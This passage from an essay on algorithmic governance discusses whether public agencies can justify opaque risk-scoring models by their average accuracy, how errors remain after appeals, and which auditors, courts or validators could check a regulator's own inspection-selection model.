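Most of these safeguards provide evidence about how well a model works in general. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that such evidence can be enough for public authorities in the United States too. They say an agency can satisfy its duty to give reasons without tracing how a model reached each result. It would have to explain what it designed the model to do, why that serves the purpose of the law, and how it tested the model. American courts often defer to agencies on such technical questions.

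Their earlier article *Regulating by Robot* (2017) makes a similar argument about fair procedure. American courts decide what procedure a person is entitled to by considering how much is at stake for her, the risk of a mistake, and the burden on the government. If a model makes fewer mistakes than officials, that counts in its favour.

Others add that human officials are opaque too. An inspector may distrust a restaurant before she can say why, and the reason she later writes down may not be what first made her suspicious. An agency can at least run a model 1,000 times with one fact changed, which it can't do with an inspector.

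Critics reply that a model's good average performance doesn't justify its individual decisions. Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year, and its officials wrongly refuse 1,000 of them, while a model would wrongly refuse only 500. The lower error rate is a good reason to adopt the model, but it doesn't help any of those 500 people show that their refusal was a mistake, because the office could truthfully tell every claimant that the model is right 95 percent of the time.

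Reasons also affect how many mistakes remain after appeals. If the officials explain their refusals, perhaps 600 of the 1,000 people they wrongly refused can show what went wrong and win. If the model gives no reasons, perhaps only 50 of the 500 people it wrongly refused can. The officials then leave 400 people wrongly refused, and the more accurate model leaves 450. With different success rates the model could leave fewer, so an agency should compare the mistakes that remain after appeals, not only those in the first decisions.

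The comparison with human officials is also weaker than it looks, because people can check what an inspector reported without knowing how her mind works. If she shuts a restaurant and reports only a bad feeling, a court won't accept her good record as a reason for closing it.

Coglianese and Lehr's argument is therefore strongest for models used to choose whom to inspect, because an official still has to find evidence before acting. It is weakest when the score alone can decide the outcome, as it could for the Houston teachers. Validation can show that a method is reasonable, but a teacher who has lost her job also needs to know whether her own score is correct.

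### Who would check a regulator's model?

A regulator could apply most of these safeguards to itself. Capital floors are an exception, since a labour inspectorate holds no capital against its mistakes. But it could similarly limit its model's influence by guaranteeing every sector a minimum number of inspections, whatever the model recommends.

| Safeguard | How an inspectorate could use it | Who could check |
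|---|---|---|
| Outcome audit | Compare the model's choices with randomly chosen inspections | National auditor |
| Simpler model | Keep running the old selection rules and compare results | Validators outside the inspection team |
| Stability test | Count how many firms change risk category after retraining | Outside experts bound to secrecy |
| Automatic halt | Stop if one district's share of inspections suddenly doubles | A senior official outside the inspection team |
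| Minimum coverage | Inspect some firms in every sector | The public, from published totals |
| Decision log | Record the score, the model's version and what the inspector saw | Courts and auditors |

The Federal Reserve recommends comparing predictions with results when a model relies heavily on expert judgment. An outcome audit would therefore suit the IRS's model for large partnerships, whose weights came from the agency's experts.

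Deciding who should do the checking is harder. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, "effective challenge" requires the people who question a model to have enough expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed. A bank's validators can meet all three requirements, and a supervisor can put pressure on the bank if they don't.

For a regulator's own model, expertise, independence and the power to order changes tend to belong to different people. The regulator's data scientists have the expertise, but they work for the agency that chose the model. Auditors such as GAO and TIGTA are independent, but they can only make recommendations. A court can order an agency to change what it does, but depends on experts to explain the model.

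More staff with technical skills would help supervisors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that supervisors may struggle to understand even inherently interpretable models, let alone the methods for explaining opaque ones. An authority that hires people to examine banks' models could also ask them to examine its own, as long as they don't report to the managers who use those models.

The OCC used AI to help prepare its examiners' framework, and it states in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. That assurance may be enough for a document that anyone can read and criticise, but it would not be enough for a confidential model that selects banks for examination, because outsiders couldn't check the result in the same way.

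A legislature could give auditors more influence without letting them run the agency. For example, it could require a regulator to respond to a serious finding within 60 days, and to suspend the model if it neither fixes the fault nor publishes a reason for disagreeing. A tax authority that suspended its model over a mistaken finding might lose some revenue while it used its old selection rules. It could limit the loss by keeping those rules in working order, as it would expect a bank to do.
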